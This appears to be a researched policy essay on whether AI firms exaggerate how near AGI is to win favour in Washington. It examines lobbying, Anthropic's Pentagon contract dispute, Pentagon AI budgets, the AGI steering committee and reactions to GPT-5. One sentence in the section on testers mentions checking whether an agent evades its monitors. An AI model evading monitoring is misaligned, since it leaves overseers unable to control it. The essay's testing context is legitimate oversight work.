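Officials first hear about most advances in AI from the companies that sell it. Critics charge that these companies exaggerate how near AGI is because they benefit when officials believe it. That belief could bring them contracts, lighter rules meant to help the country keep up in a race, or protection from rivals through export controls and safety laws that newcomers can't afford to follow. Lindsay describes a market for hype in which AI firms, defense contractors and the Pentagon's own buying offices all benefit from the fear that China or Russia will reach superintelligence first.

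### What the companies told Washington

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* collects many examples. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions of federal dollars to compete. One official later concluded that the story was "just being used as a sales pitch".

The day after President Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang of Scale AI ran a full-page advertisement in the *Washington Post*. It read "Dear President Trump, America Must Win the AI War" and linked to a five-point plan. Scale prepares data for AI systems and had won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022. In its 2025 comments on the administration's AI plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and used it to support every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data. The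 investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that said a California bill on safety testing would "let China take the lead on AI".

The companies also spent money on politics. OpenAI reported $1.76 million in federal lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 the year before, though Meta spent about $24 million. In August 2025, Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman launched Leading the Future, a political fund that raised over $100 million for candidates who support the industry.

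The Pentagon's direct payments to the AI laboratories have been small compared with private investment. By July 2025 it had signed agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI worth up to $200 million each, with no guarantee that it would spend the full amount. A few months earlier, OpenAI had raised up to $40 billion from investors, 200 times the maximum value of its Pentagon agreement. If OpenAI was exaggerating for money, it had far more to gain from persuading investors than from persuading the Pentagon. Government contracts matter more to companies such as Palantir, which won contracts worth up to $10 billion.

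Most of these examples are about China, not AGI. Scale's advertisement would have made just as much sense if AGI were fifty years away. The examples are good evidence that companies use fear of China to get what they want, but only Altman's 2017 pitch clearly combines that fear with AGI.

Talk of imminent AGI may no longer be a good way to win favor. Transformer reports that several members of the Biden administration believed AGI was imminent, but Sriram Krishnan, an AI adviser in Trump's White House, called the idea "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". Curi reported in *Washington's message to AI execs* (October 2026) that lawmakers and the White House had come to see AI company leaders as a serious political liability.

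### Promises that nobody can check yet

The AI Now Institute argues that the promise of AGI keeps investors paying for ever more chips and data centers, which strengthens the few companies that already control them. It thinks warnings of extinction have a similar effect, because they also portray AI as all-powerful and encourage the idea that America must keep it from China.

*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, a theoretical paper by Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), tries to explain why the promise of AGI lasts. Ordinary hype about a new phone ends within months, when people try the phone. "Deep hype" is a promise to transform civilization at some vague future time, so nobody can show today that it is false. For example, Altman wrote in September 2024 that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away, which could mean 2030 (2,000 days) or 2038 (5,000 days). A month later,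 Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that powerful AI could come as early as 2026, or much later.

The paper adds that such dates often shift with funding cycles and competition, but it does not compare the timing of forecasts with that of funding rounds. One of its own examples suggests otherwise. In 2011, years before the investment boom, DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg gave AGI a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2028, which is close to what some company leaders say now.

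### What a motive can prove

If a company would say that AGI was near whether or not it believed so, an official should ignore the statement, because it gives her no reason to think AGI is either near or far away. Similarly, a surgeon earns more if a patient agrees to an operation, which is a good reason to get a second opinion but doesn't show that the patient is healthy.

Officials can check companies' claims against independent tests. They can also look at whether people in the industry act in ways that would make little financial sense if they didn't believe their own claims. Aschenbrenner's hedge fund, which Transformer says now manages over $1.5 billion, profits when other investors come to share his views on AGI. But it could lose a great deal if he is wrong, so the fund is some evidence that he is sincere.

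In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research. They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating this research. Signing required little sacrifice, and many of the signers presumably own company shares, but it would be odd for so many people to join in a sales trick that invites limits on their own work. The statement is good evidence that people inside the companies believe automation could be close, and weaker evidence that they are right.

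Anthropic's prospectus for its stock offering is even weaker evidence. In it, the company warned that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). But investors are much more likely to sue a company for leaving out a risk than for exaggerating one, so companies risk little by including such warnings.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

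In early 2026 Anthropic gave up military work that it could have kept. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarizes a court's account of the events. Anthropic let the Pentagon use its model Claude but prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts, and on February 24 he gave Amodei three days to agree. According to Constantin (2026), in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*, Amodei rejected the wording because American law permits some domestic surveillance that he wanted to rule out.

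Anthropic refused on February 26, and President Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using its technology. On March 3 Hegseth formally declared Claude a "significant supply chain risk", and his department then ordered it removed within 180 days. Emil Michael told reporters that the Pentagon had moved about 90 percent of its classified AI work to other suppliers by September 10 and expected to move the rest that month, according to Claims Journal.

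Anthropic sued in two courts, with opposite results. In August Judge Rita Lin in California found that the government wanted to make a public example of the company for criticizing it. On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one, while Lin's ruling still stood, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The majority accepted that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law was not meant to punish a contractor for openly enforcing its terms. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the court to agree, but it had not decided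 by November 20.

The dispute could cost Anthropic far more than one agreement worth up to $200 million. Nolan reports that the prospectus warned of "significant reputational harm" and of customers delaying or abandoning purchases. The refusal may have pleased employees and customers who dislike military AI, but a company willing to say or do anything for contracts and favor would have accepted Hegseth's terms.

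But the dispute concerned the use of existing models, so it is not evidence that Anthropic is right about AGI. Amodei said at the time that frontier models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, which a company intent on exaggerating its product's abilities would be unlikely to say. Shanahan, the retired general who ran Project Maven, holds the same view.

### The six-week delay

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the company wanted to improve security and alignment first, and that no incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks very substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

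Outsiders can't easily tell how much the delay cost because they don't know whether Anthropic would have been ready to start in November. Parekh (2026), citing Reuters, reports in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero* that the shares rose about 8 percent in early trading that day, so investors didn't seem worried. But a volatile stock's price on one morning is a poor measure, and Amodei announced several other things in the same essay that could have moved it.

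In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reports that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days in the model used by the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote "AI 2027". He thinks this is a slight underestimate, but the effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues. Amodei also said that, as an experiment, Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. Lifland expects this to matter more, postponing the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic keeps it up throughout a period of rapid progress.

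A company can lose a lot of sales from a six-week product delay even if the delay barely slows the arrival of dangerous AI, so the estimate of two to three days does not measure what Anthropic gave up. The estimate also does not help the skeptics, because Lifland and his colleagues think the danger is real and want a much longer pause.

### "Regulatory capture"

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump and formerly his AI czar, accuses AI companies of using their warnings to seek "regulatory capture", in which an industry gets the government to write rules that protect it from competition. Hallas (2026), in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*, reports that he also suggested someone had "orchestrated" the resignation of Jacob Coxon, the Anthropic engineer whose warning spread widely in September. Doescher (2026), in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for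 Anthropic to stay on top*, argues that Anthropic has a financial motive to seek such rules, because it can't afford to let many more competitors into the market unless its revenue keeps growing at an extraordinary rate.

Amodei's proposals fit this explanation only partly. He wants frontier companies to undergo outside testing, give independent evaluators roughly the access that employees have, and wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve its successors. He also wants the government to be able to block dangerous models. These rules would burden Anthropic and do little to stop a small start-up. They would do more to hinder a well-funded newcomer or a company that wanted to publish a very capable open-weight model.

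Sacks also asked why the companies need the government's permission to slow down, as Bolt (2026) reported in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*. The employees had already given the usual answer in their statement: a company that slows down alone would fall behind its competitors. Two months after Sacks asked, Anthropic did slow down alone, but only slightly, setting itself a 14-day wait while asking for a legal minimum of at least 60 days. Either a fear of falling behind or a wish to restrict its rivals would explain this.

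The charge cannot be refuted if critics apply it to every position a company takes. Andreessen Horowitz fought safety rules and Anthropic asked for them, and a cynic can attribute both to greed. It is more useful to ask who would lose money under a particular law, and whether the law would still be a good idea if its supporters were selfish.

### Three claims that outsiders could check

In January 2025 Altman predicted that AI agents might "join the workforce" that year. In October 2025 the best agent on the Remote Labor Index, a test of freelance projects by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, completed only 2.5 percent of them to an acceptable standard. Agents now do much of the programming at the leading laboratories, but in November 2026 the best models still did not meet Epoch AI's standard for an employee on any task. Altman's prediction was premature, though more accurate for programming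 than for office work in general.

Wang warned a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. If he meant all spending, he was almost certainly wrong. Transformer notes that Microsoft alone invested $13 billion in OpenAI, while Zhipu, one of China's leading AI developers, raised about $2 billion in total. Epoch AI's figures on computing power also show a very large American lead. If Wang meant military spending, outsiders have no good way to check, because China keeps much of it secret.

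In April 2026, Anthropic claimed that Claude Mythos Preview was dangerously good at hacking. The AI Security Institute's network test supported the claim, which could otherwise have been taken for advertising. In that test, Mythos did something no earlier model had managed, though not reliably.

Three cases can't establish a rule, but it makes sense that the claim about an existing model held up best. Governments, customers and competitors can test a model within weeks, so a company that lies about one is likely to get caught. Nobody can test a forecast until its date arrives, and few people outside the intelligence agencies can check a claim about China's secret programs. Officials who depend on vendors for technical advice should be most careful about those two kinds of claim.

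### Who gains from doubt

Skeptics also have interests, as do some companies that would prefer officials to worry less about AGI. The table lists possible motives, which don't establish what anyone privately believes.

| Who | What they would like officials to believe | What they could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Scale AI, Palantir | China may overtake America in military AI. | Pentagon contracts |
| Anthropic | Powerful AI is near and dangerous. | Chip export controls and rules that also bind its rivals |
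| Nvidia | America wins by selling its technology widely. | Chip sales to China |
| An armed service | AI will change war slowly. | Money for the ships, aircraft and troops it already wants |
| Makers of cheap drones | Numbers matter more than the best AI model. | Orders |
| Skeptical scholars | Their theories of war and technology still hold. | Reputation and influence |

Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train advanced AI, has called export controls "misguided". The case for strict controls is much weaker if AGI is far away, so the company has a large financial interest in skepticism about near-term AGI. Transformer lists Sacks as an investor in Palantir, Meta, Amazon and xAI, all of which could be hurt by rules on advanced AI.

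A scholar who has argued for twenty years that new weapons rarely decide wars would also be embarrassed if AGI decided one. This motive involves much less money, but people can be very reluctant to give up a theory they are known for. When Emil Michael dismissed Coxon's warning in September, his department was fighting Coxon's former employer in court. That gave him a reason to dismiss the warning, but it doesn't make him wrong.

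## Whether AGI planning takes resources from existing AI

Some skeptics argue that when governments prepare for AGI, they take money and attention away from AI that already works. This concern applies whether or not the AI companies are sincere. The best-known version of the argument is Horowitz and Kahn's "The Cost of the AGI Delusion" (*Foreign Affairs*, September 2025).

Unlike most claims about AGI, this one is partly about budgets, and the Pentagon publishes much of its own. Budget documents show how much money officials asked for and what they said it was for, but they reveal little about classified work and don't show how senior officials spend their time.

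### Horowitz and Kahn's case for adoption first

Horowitz and Kahn doubted that superintelligence was imminent. In their view, the best language models of 2025 had many of the same weaknesses as those of 2022. The models reasoned shallowly, did badly on unfamiliar problems, lacked long-term memory, could not keep learning after training and still made things up.

They also rejected the idea that AI competition is a race with a finish line. Nicolaus Otto built the first modern combustion engine in Germany in 1876, but companies around the world later made fortunes from cars, and Ford took its early lead by improving production rather than engines. If AI develops the same way, no country will keep its rivals from competing by inventing AGI first, and the competition will probably last a generation.

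Horowitz and Kahn think China is closer to the right approach. It is putting robots to work faster than the United States, and its AI Plus initiative aims for widespread AI adoption in particular industries by 2027. By 2030, the Chinese government wants AI to be part of the country's infrastructure. Horowitz and Kahn acknowledge that China is also investing in AGI, so it is an example of a country doing both.

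Their advice to Washington is mostly practical:

- Train public employees of all kinds to use AI and to avoid trusting it too much.
- Take advantage of the nearly free access that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic were offering the government.
- Modernize government computers and connect data that agencies keep in separate systems.
- Spend billions of dollars on procurement over the next few years, especially for the Pentagon.
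- Give university researchers computing power and data through a public program, the National AI Research Resource.

Horowitz and Kahn expect large gains from routine applications, such as predicting when equipment will need repair and handling procurement paperwork. Success in government would also encourage private companies, whose record with AI so far is poor. They cite estimates that over 80 percent of AI projects fail to deliver results and that 88 percent of pilot projects never reach production.

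The claim that the models do "shallow reasoning" is outdated, since AI systems now solve famous open problems in mathematics. But the advice hardly depends on that claim, because clean data and trained staff become more valuable as the models improve.

Horowitz and Kahn give much less evidence that planning for AGI has already taken resources from existing AI. To show that Washington is fixated on AGI, they cite remarks by members of Congress, a bill, a commission's report and Biden-era executive orders that they say were partly based on concerns about AGI. They don't name a program that lost money or staff as a result. They attribute the failed pilot projects to poor integration and to tools that didn't suit the problem, which would happen without any focus on AGI.

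They are also less opposed to AGI planning than their title suggests. They say officials should keep thinking about AGI, and that money for research, chip factories and power plants would help with both AGI and existing AI. In the same month, RAND published a collection of essays on the AGI race that Horowitz had co-edited. Their argument is strongest as a warning about what a country might give up by rushing to build AGI.

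The July 2025 CNAS commentary "Stop Obsessing Over AGI" has the same weakness. It says that America lacks "thoughtful, deliberate, and evidence-based deployment and adoption strategies", and that anxiety about AGI brings the laboratories more users, data and revenue. Its examples are students, parents and teachers rather than soldiers. It also praises the Trump administration's AI Action Plan for leaving AGI out, which weakens the claim that the government was obsessed with AGI. Horowitz and Kahn noticed the omission too, but thought the plan still favored a race for technological dominance.

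### A test for diversion

To prove that AGI planning had harmed existing AI, a critic would need evidence of three things:

1. Money, staff, computing power or leaders' time went to AGI.
2. A project that used existing AI went short.
3. The spending on AGI caused the shortage. A memo moving people from one project to the other would be good evidence.

### What the Pentagon asked for

The Pentagon requested about $1.8 billion for AI for fiscal 2025. The Department of War's *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (2026) puts the fiscal 2027 request at $58.5 billion. The later figure includes command networks and huge data centers, so the two aren't strictly comparable, but the increase is still enormous.

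The table lists the main items in that request and two from the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026). Those two may overlap with the others. The last column is a judgment based on the published descriptions.

| Item | Request | Stated purpose | Is it for AGI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Arsenal | $46.0 billion | Government-owned supercomputers and secure data centers | Unclear |
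| Integration | $6.8 billion | Putting available AI into weapons, systems and office work | No |
| Maven and a related targeting network | $2.3 billion | Command and targeting | No |
| AI research | $2.2 billion | New technical approaches | Perhaps a little |
| AI-enabled deterrence | $2.4 billion | Classified | Unknown |
| "Pace Setting Projects" | $0.5 billion | Automating cyber, intelligence, production and repair work | No |

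The department calls its AI program "Applied Artificial Intelligence" and describes it, without mentioning AGI, as a way to get commercial models to the troops quickly.

Any AGI funding is most likely in the AI Arsenal. Part of the AI Arsenal would support a "strategic training core", which the department does not explain. The term could refer to adapting commercial models to classified data, which is ordinary work, or to training a very large new model. Vincent reported a $29.5 billion plan for the AI Arsenal and connected it to the Pentagon's effort to use commercial models in battle management. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military’s own AI infrastructure* covers a purchasing line that had no money in fiscal 2025 or 2026. The $29.5 billion and the $4.2 billion both appear to be parts of the $46 billion.

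All $46 billion depends on a future reconciliation bill, a type of budget bill that the Senate can pass by a simple majority. Without it, the AI request would shrink to $12.5 billion at most. That cut would hurt existing AI far more than any known spending on AGI. The Senate Armed Services Committee's bill authorizes the ordinary part of the defense request.

The science and technology budget would fall by 8 percent, from $27.8 billion to $25.7 billion. The department says it moved $1.5 billion out of research that was underperforming or not specific to defense, and that extra money in 2026 had let it start some work early. It does not mention AGI as a reason for the cut.

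### What happened to Replicator

In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap drones within two years to counter China. Replicator is the kind of program that would suffer if enthusiasm for AGI were taking resources from existing technology. It did suffer, but Defense One (2026) attributes its troubles to congressional criticism of its slow progress and to the lack of a permanent home or consistent funding. The Pentagon dissolved it in late 2025 and gave its work to a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group.

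That group received $225.9 million in fiscal 2026, and the Pentagon wants up to $54.6 billion for it in 2027, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026). Much of this 240-fold increase comes from regrouping existing spending. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the request covers all of the department's work on unmanned systems, including training and maintenance. The Pentagon had already sought $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in 2026, so its request for them has grown about fourfold.

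This money is uncertain too. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026) reports that only $1 billion is in the base budget and calls relying on reconciliation for the rest a gamble. Still, the request shows what the Pentagon wants. Jules Hurst, who was performing the duties of comptroller, told reporters that the more than $70 billion for drones and counter-drone weapons was going into "existing systems and technologies". This is the Pentagon's largest drone request ever, and it would be unlikely to make such a request if AGI were distracting it.

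### The AI Futures Steering Committee

The clearest example of official AGI planning is the steering committee that Congress created in December 2025. Senator Rounds's bill had called it the Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) describes the compromise version, which renamed it the AI Futures Steering Committee. The Pentagon gave up on Replicator before Congress created the committee, so the committee can't have been the cause.

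Congress gave the defense secretary until April 1, 2026, to set it up. The deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff are its chairs, and the law names 13 senior posts in all. It has several duties:

- write a policy for adopting and governing future AI systems, including AGI
- forecast which technologies could lead to AGI
- assess what adversaries may do with AI, including AGI, and develop defenses
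- study how advanced or general-purpose AI would affect commanders
- plan the Pentagon's own adoption of such AI, with measurable goals and estimates of the money, people and infrastructure it needs

The committee's work on adoption is close to what Horowitz and Kahn asked for, so they should welcome it. That work would not take the committee's time away from existing AI.

The committee must meet at least once every three months. Its report is due on January 31, 2027, and the Pentagon has to publish the unclassified part. The committee expires at the end of 2027.

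There appears to be no public record of the planning body meeting, though the law doesn't require the Pentagon to announce a meeting. Senator Jim Banks asked in March for a briefing on the plans. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, an analysis for the Institute for Law & AI, found no public sign by June 30 that the Pentagon had even established the body.

The law gives the committee no staff or budget of its own, so it mainly uses the time of officials and their aides. If all 13 named officials met for two hours four times a year, and an aide to each spent ten hours preparing for every meeting, the total would be 624 hours a year, less than a third of one full-time employee's year. These assumptions are invented and leave out the work of writing the report. The deputy secretary's time is also much scarcer than an aide's. Even so, the total would be tiny for an organization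 of about 3 million people.

Leaders' attention is the resource most likely to run short. The same defense act created a team to assess the AI models the Pentagon already uses, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer leads that team and also sits on the steering committee. If the officer's AGI duties delayed the assessments, AGI planning would be taking resources from existing AI. But Congress set a slow schedule from the start, with standards due in June 2027 and assessments of major systems due in January 2028.

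The rest of the act is mostly about other things. Basumallik and colleagues count nearly two dozen provisions on AI, many of which concern current capabilities, according to Lawfare. Existing AI also has dedicated staff. *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation* (Collins, 2026) describes a team that is helping units such as the 82nd Airborne Division streamline their work. Basumallik and colleagues worry about the opposite problem, that busy officials will delegate the steering committee's work to subordinates and treat it as a formality.

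The government's use of the term "super intelligence" is not evidence that resources are being diverted from existing AI either. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) reports that the force has no statutory authority. In November the Pentagon renamed its chief AI office the "Super Intelligence Office", but *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (Military AI, 2026) says the office's mission and programs have not changed.

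Critics say that AGI planning takes resources from existing AI, but they have not shown it. The known AGI work is small, Replicator seems to have failed for other reasons, and no public document connects AGI planning to a loss of resources in existing AI programs. A classified AGI program could be diverting resources, but critics would need some evidence that it exists.

### The case for getting ready

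Some people who take AGI seriously want many of the same things as the skeptics. Sean Lavelle, a Navy engineering officer, argued in an article for West Point's Modern War Institute that the armed forces should prepare for AGI by building what AGI could not supply by itself, such as laboratories, test ranges and factories. Developing a weapon takes experiments, design, testing and production as well as ideas, so these facilities would become the bottlenecks if AGI made good ideas abundant.

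Lavelle wants factories that can switch quickly between designs, and steady orders for cheap, short-lived weapons to keep them busy. He would also expand laboratories and test ranges, and connect every military platform to satellites in low orbit so that data from a two-hour flight could reach an American data center in seconds. His example is the P-51 Mustang, a Second World War fighter that became much better after pilots reported its faults and engineers gave it a new engine. AGI would need similar reports from the field, or it would solve the wrong problems.

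Most of this would be useful even if AGI never came. A factory that can change designs quickly could make better drones now, and current AI could analyze the flight data. But Lavelle suggests paying for more production with money from maintenance, which could leave the forces with fewer working aircraft and vehicles if a war started next year. His plan is more likely to take money from existing weapons than from existing AI.

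Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, is more alarmed. In a talk titled *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, he said the country had perhaps three years, or 1,000 days, before AGI forced some very hard choices. He distinguishes an economic and military race with China, which America should win, from a race to superintelligence, which he thinks nobody can win. His program has three parts:

- "Protect" means tighter export controls, better security at AI laboratories, stronger defenses against attack and much more research on controlling AI.
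- "Promote" means faster adoption, including in the Pentagon, which he wants to be twice as lethal at half the cost.
- "Prepare" means classified tests of dangerous abilities, early warning of foreign AGI projects and plans for emergencies. He would also seek a treaty with China, and he wants the government to have options for nationalizing AGI development.

Beall agrees with Horowitz and Kahn about adoption, and his tests and warning systems could be fairly cheap. But he also calls for funding research on controlling AI at the level of the Manhattan Project, which cost about $2 billion at the time, or more than $30 billion in today's money. That is over 13 times the Pentagon's 2027 request for AI research. If the money came out of the existing AI budget, AGI planning would take resources from existing AI, as Horowitz and Kahn warn. Beall would probably reply that losing control of AGI would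 do far more harm.

### Data, computing power and testers

Planning for AGI and using existing AI compete least over data. Once someone has corrected the Air Force's repair records, current models can use them to predict breakdowns, and much better models can use them later. Secure cloud access is similar, because the approvals and connections that let staff use today's models would also help them use new ones.

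AGI planning and existing AI compete more over computing power, because a chip can do only one job at a time. If the Pentagon had 10,000 chips and its staff needed 7,000 of them for ordinary work, a training run on 5,000 would leave the staff 2,000 short until it finished. The AI Arsenal plan includes commercial capacity for busy periods, which would ease the conflict but cost money. More chips would also help both goals once the training was over.

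Skilled testers may be the hardest resource to share, because few people have both the technical ability and the security clearance. Some of their work would serve both AGI planning and existing AI. Testing whether a model can break into a network helps officials prepare for more dangerous systems and defend today's networks. Testing whether an agent evades its monitors is also useful before the Army lets it order spare parts. But testers who spend a month studying a hypothetical AGI can't use that time to check a targeting system that officers already use. After Minab, that choice would be hard to justify unless the Pentagon hired more testers.

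## The GPT-5 release and talk of an AI bubble

Horowitz and Kahn opened "The Cost of the AGI Delusion" with GPT-5, which OpenAI released on August 7, 2025. That autumn, many other skeptics cited the model as a sign that AGI was further away than AI companies had said, and some predicted a financial crash. Reviews and share prices reflected what people expected at the time and are poor evidence of what the models could do.

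### What OpenAI promised and what users got

Sam Altman had been raising expectations for months before GPT-5's release. In January 2025 he wrote that OpenAI was "now confident we know how to build AGI" (Goldman, 2025, *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley’s latest vibe shift*). That month he also told Donald Trump that AGI would arrive during Trump's term, as Horowitz and Kahn recount in the essay that Vandenbroeck reposted. The day before the release, he posted a picture of the Death Star, the planet-destroying weapon from *Star Wars*.

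Altman told journalists that GPT-5 felt like talking to "a PhD-level expert in any topic", Fortune (2025) reported. But he also said it was not AGI, partly because it could not keep learning, according to Semafor's *OpenAI debuts GPT-5, calling it major upgrade from previous models*. OpenAI called the model "a significant leap in intelligence" in *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) and said it matched or outperformed experts in roughly half the cases on an internal test of office work.

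The launch went badly. ChatGPT now used a "router" to decide whether a question should go to a fast model or a slower, more capable one, and the router failed immediately, according to *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence*. OpenAI had also removed its older models without warning. Users disliked GPT-5's colder personality so much that the company brought back GPT-4o. *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch* (Roytburg, 2025) covers Altman's apology. These were failures of product design and revealed little about how capable the best version of GPT-5 was.

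The early test results were better evidence, but unspectacular. Wildeford reported in *GPT-5* that the model was roughly level with Google's and xAI's models on PhD-level science questions and failed to beat xAI's Grok 4 on two sets of abstract puzzles. It improved in mathematics, but only in line with the trend. The *New Yorker* asked, "What if A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?"

### Why a disappointing model was still on trend

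METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks that AI agents can do. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates how long skilled people take to do each of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software. METR has an agent attempt each task several times, then calculates the task length at which the agent should succeed half the time. This "time horizon" was 2 hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* puts it at about five minutes for GPT-4 and nine seconds for GPT-3.

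Epoch AI used METR's results to compare the two steps between generations. The last column follows from the other two.

| Step | Months between releases | Growth in time horizon | Time to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 to GPT-4 | 34 | 36 times | 6.6 months |
| GPT-4 to GPT-5 | 29 | 25 times | 6.2 months |

The jump to GPT-5 was smaller in total but slightly faster per month, and both jumps fit METR's long-run estimate of a doubling about every seven months.

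People were disappointed because they compared GPT-5 with the models of the previous few months. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests, GPT-4 scored 126 and GPT-5 scored 150. But OpenAI's o3 had already scored 147 in April 2025, so users had seen about seven eighths of the improvement before GPT-5 came out in August. If OpenAI had skipped the models in between, or had released o3 as GPT-5, the reception might have been very different.

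Some critics also used tests on which another large jump was impossible. *New Scientist* reported that GPT-5's gains on many tests were smaller than GPT-4's. One of its examples was a test of general knowledge on which scores had risen from 44 percent for GPT-3 to 86 percent for GPT-4, so no later model could gain more than 14 points.

METR's time horizon is good evidence that progress had not stalled, but it can't show that AGI was near. A model that succeeds half the time on well-defined programming tasks may do much worse in an office, where goals are unclear and colleagues have to agree. In the week after the launch, Transformer's *GPT-5's botched launch has serious consequences* noted new METR research in which AI agents often wrote working code that nobody could use without further changes.

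### How Washington used the episode

David Sacks, then Trump's AI czar, responded on August 9 with a post that Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reprints in full. He wrote that "the Doomer narratives were wrong" because they had predicted that the leading model would improve itself, leave the others behind and quickly become a superintelligence. Instead, he said, five American companies had models of similar ability and kept overtaking one another. He called this a "Goldilocks" situation because competition would help America win the AI race without giving one company or government too much power.

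Sacks's evidence counts against the claim that one company was already pulling away. It is only weak evidence against Aschenbrenner and "AI 2027", because both expected a runaway lead only after AI had taken over AI research, which had not happened by August 2025. Until then, several companies could all improve quickly and remain close together. Sacks also wrote that the situation could change.

He also praised the models' "strong improvement", and in January 2026 he warned that pessimism could cause America to lose the AI race, according to Fortune (2026).

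Sriram Krishnan, the White House adviser, said the idea of imminent AGI had been "effectively proven wrong". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *Yes, AI Continues to Make Rapid Progress* (2025) that this was reasonable if "imminent" meant within six months or a year. But one underwhelming model from one company, he argued, could not rule out AGI within several years, the period that matters for policy.

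Eric Schmidt and Selina Xu published "Silicon Valley Needs to Stop Obsessing Over Superhuman A.I." (New Savanna, 2025) in the *New York Times* on August 19. Schmidt had said in April that AGI would arrive "within three to five years". In July he was still discussing how to find enough electricity for superintelligence, according to *Ex-Google CEO says superintelligence is tech's holy grail* (Smith, 2025). The essay was a clear change of emphasis, though not necessarily of forecast.

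Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, followed in the same newspaper with an essay on the "fever dream" of imminent superintelligence. He argued that GPT-5 showed that making models bigger no longer worked well. Mowshowitz replied that GPT-5 was a poor test of that claim because OpenAI had designed it to use computing power efficiently and had not made it much bigger. Marcus also told Mowshowitz that he expected AGI in roughly 8 to 15 years. A defense ministry may take that long to develop a new aircraft, so this forecast does not give it a reason to ignore AGI.

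### Which arguments were new

Much of the skeptical case, including some of the best-known pieces, was published before GPT-5's release. An article in Lawfare, for example, argued that even a ten-year delay to AGI would call for different policies.

| Author | Date in 2025 | Connection to GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Narayanan and Kapoor, "AGI is not a milestone" | May | None |
| CNAS, "Stop Obsessing Over AGI" | July | None |
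| Sacks | August 9 | Direct response to the latest models |
| Schmidt and Xu | August 19 | Probably encouraged by the reception |
| Marcus | September | Direct response, though he wrote that deep learning was "hitting a wall" in 2022 |
| Horowitz and Kahn | September | Opening example and part of the evidence |
| Lindsay | November 24 | None mentioned |

Horowitz and Kahn wrote that GPT-5 looked "more like a normal advancement than a transformative breakthrough". That was a fair assessment, but their main argument about adoption doesn't depend on it. Lindsay's argument is about what computers are, so a far better GPT-5 would presumably not have changed his mind. The release gave these writers a larger audience and a topical example but few new arguments, so their work shouldn't be counted as several independent findings that progress had slowed.

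### How long the change lasted

Commentary did change, in what Goldman called a "wholesale vibe shift". Obsolete quotes Dave Kasten, an AI safety advocate, as saying that talk of GPT-5 as a "failure" had already spread widely in Washington. Transformer expressed concern that policymakers would now see less need to prepare for much more powerful AI.

There is less evidence that many people changed their beliefs. Most prominent skeptics already held their views before August, and some believers did not change theirs. Anthropic's Jack Clark said on August 31 that a very powerful AI system could still be buildable by the end of 2026. Nobody seems to have surveyed defense officials before and after the release, so it is unclear how many changed their minds.

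The evidence that the new mood affected policy is even weaker. Obsolete links the mood to Trump's decision to let Nvidia sell its H20 chips to China, which it says came shortly after Sacks's post. But Nvidia had announced in mid-July that the government would allow those sales to resume. The administration had also left AGI out of its AI Action Plan before GPT-5 was released. In December, Congress still went ahead with a Pentagon committee whose duties include AGI.

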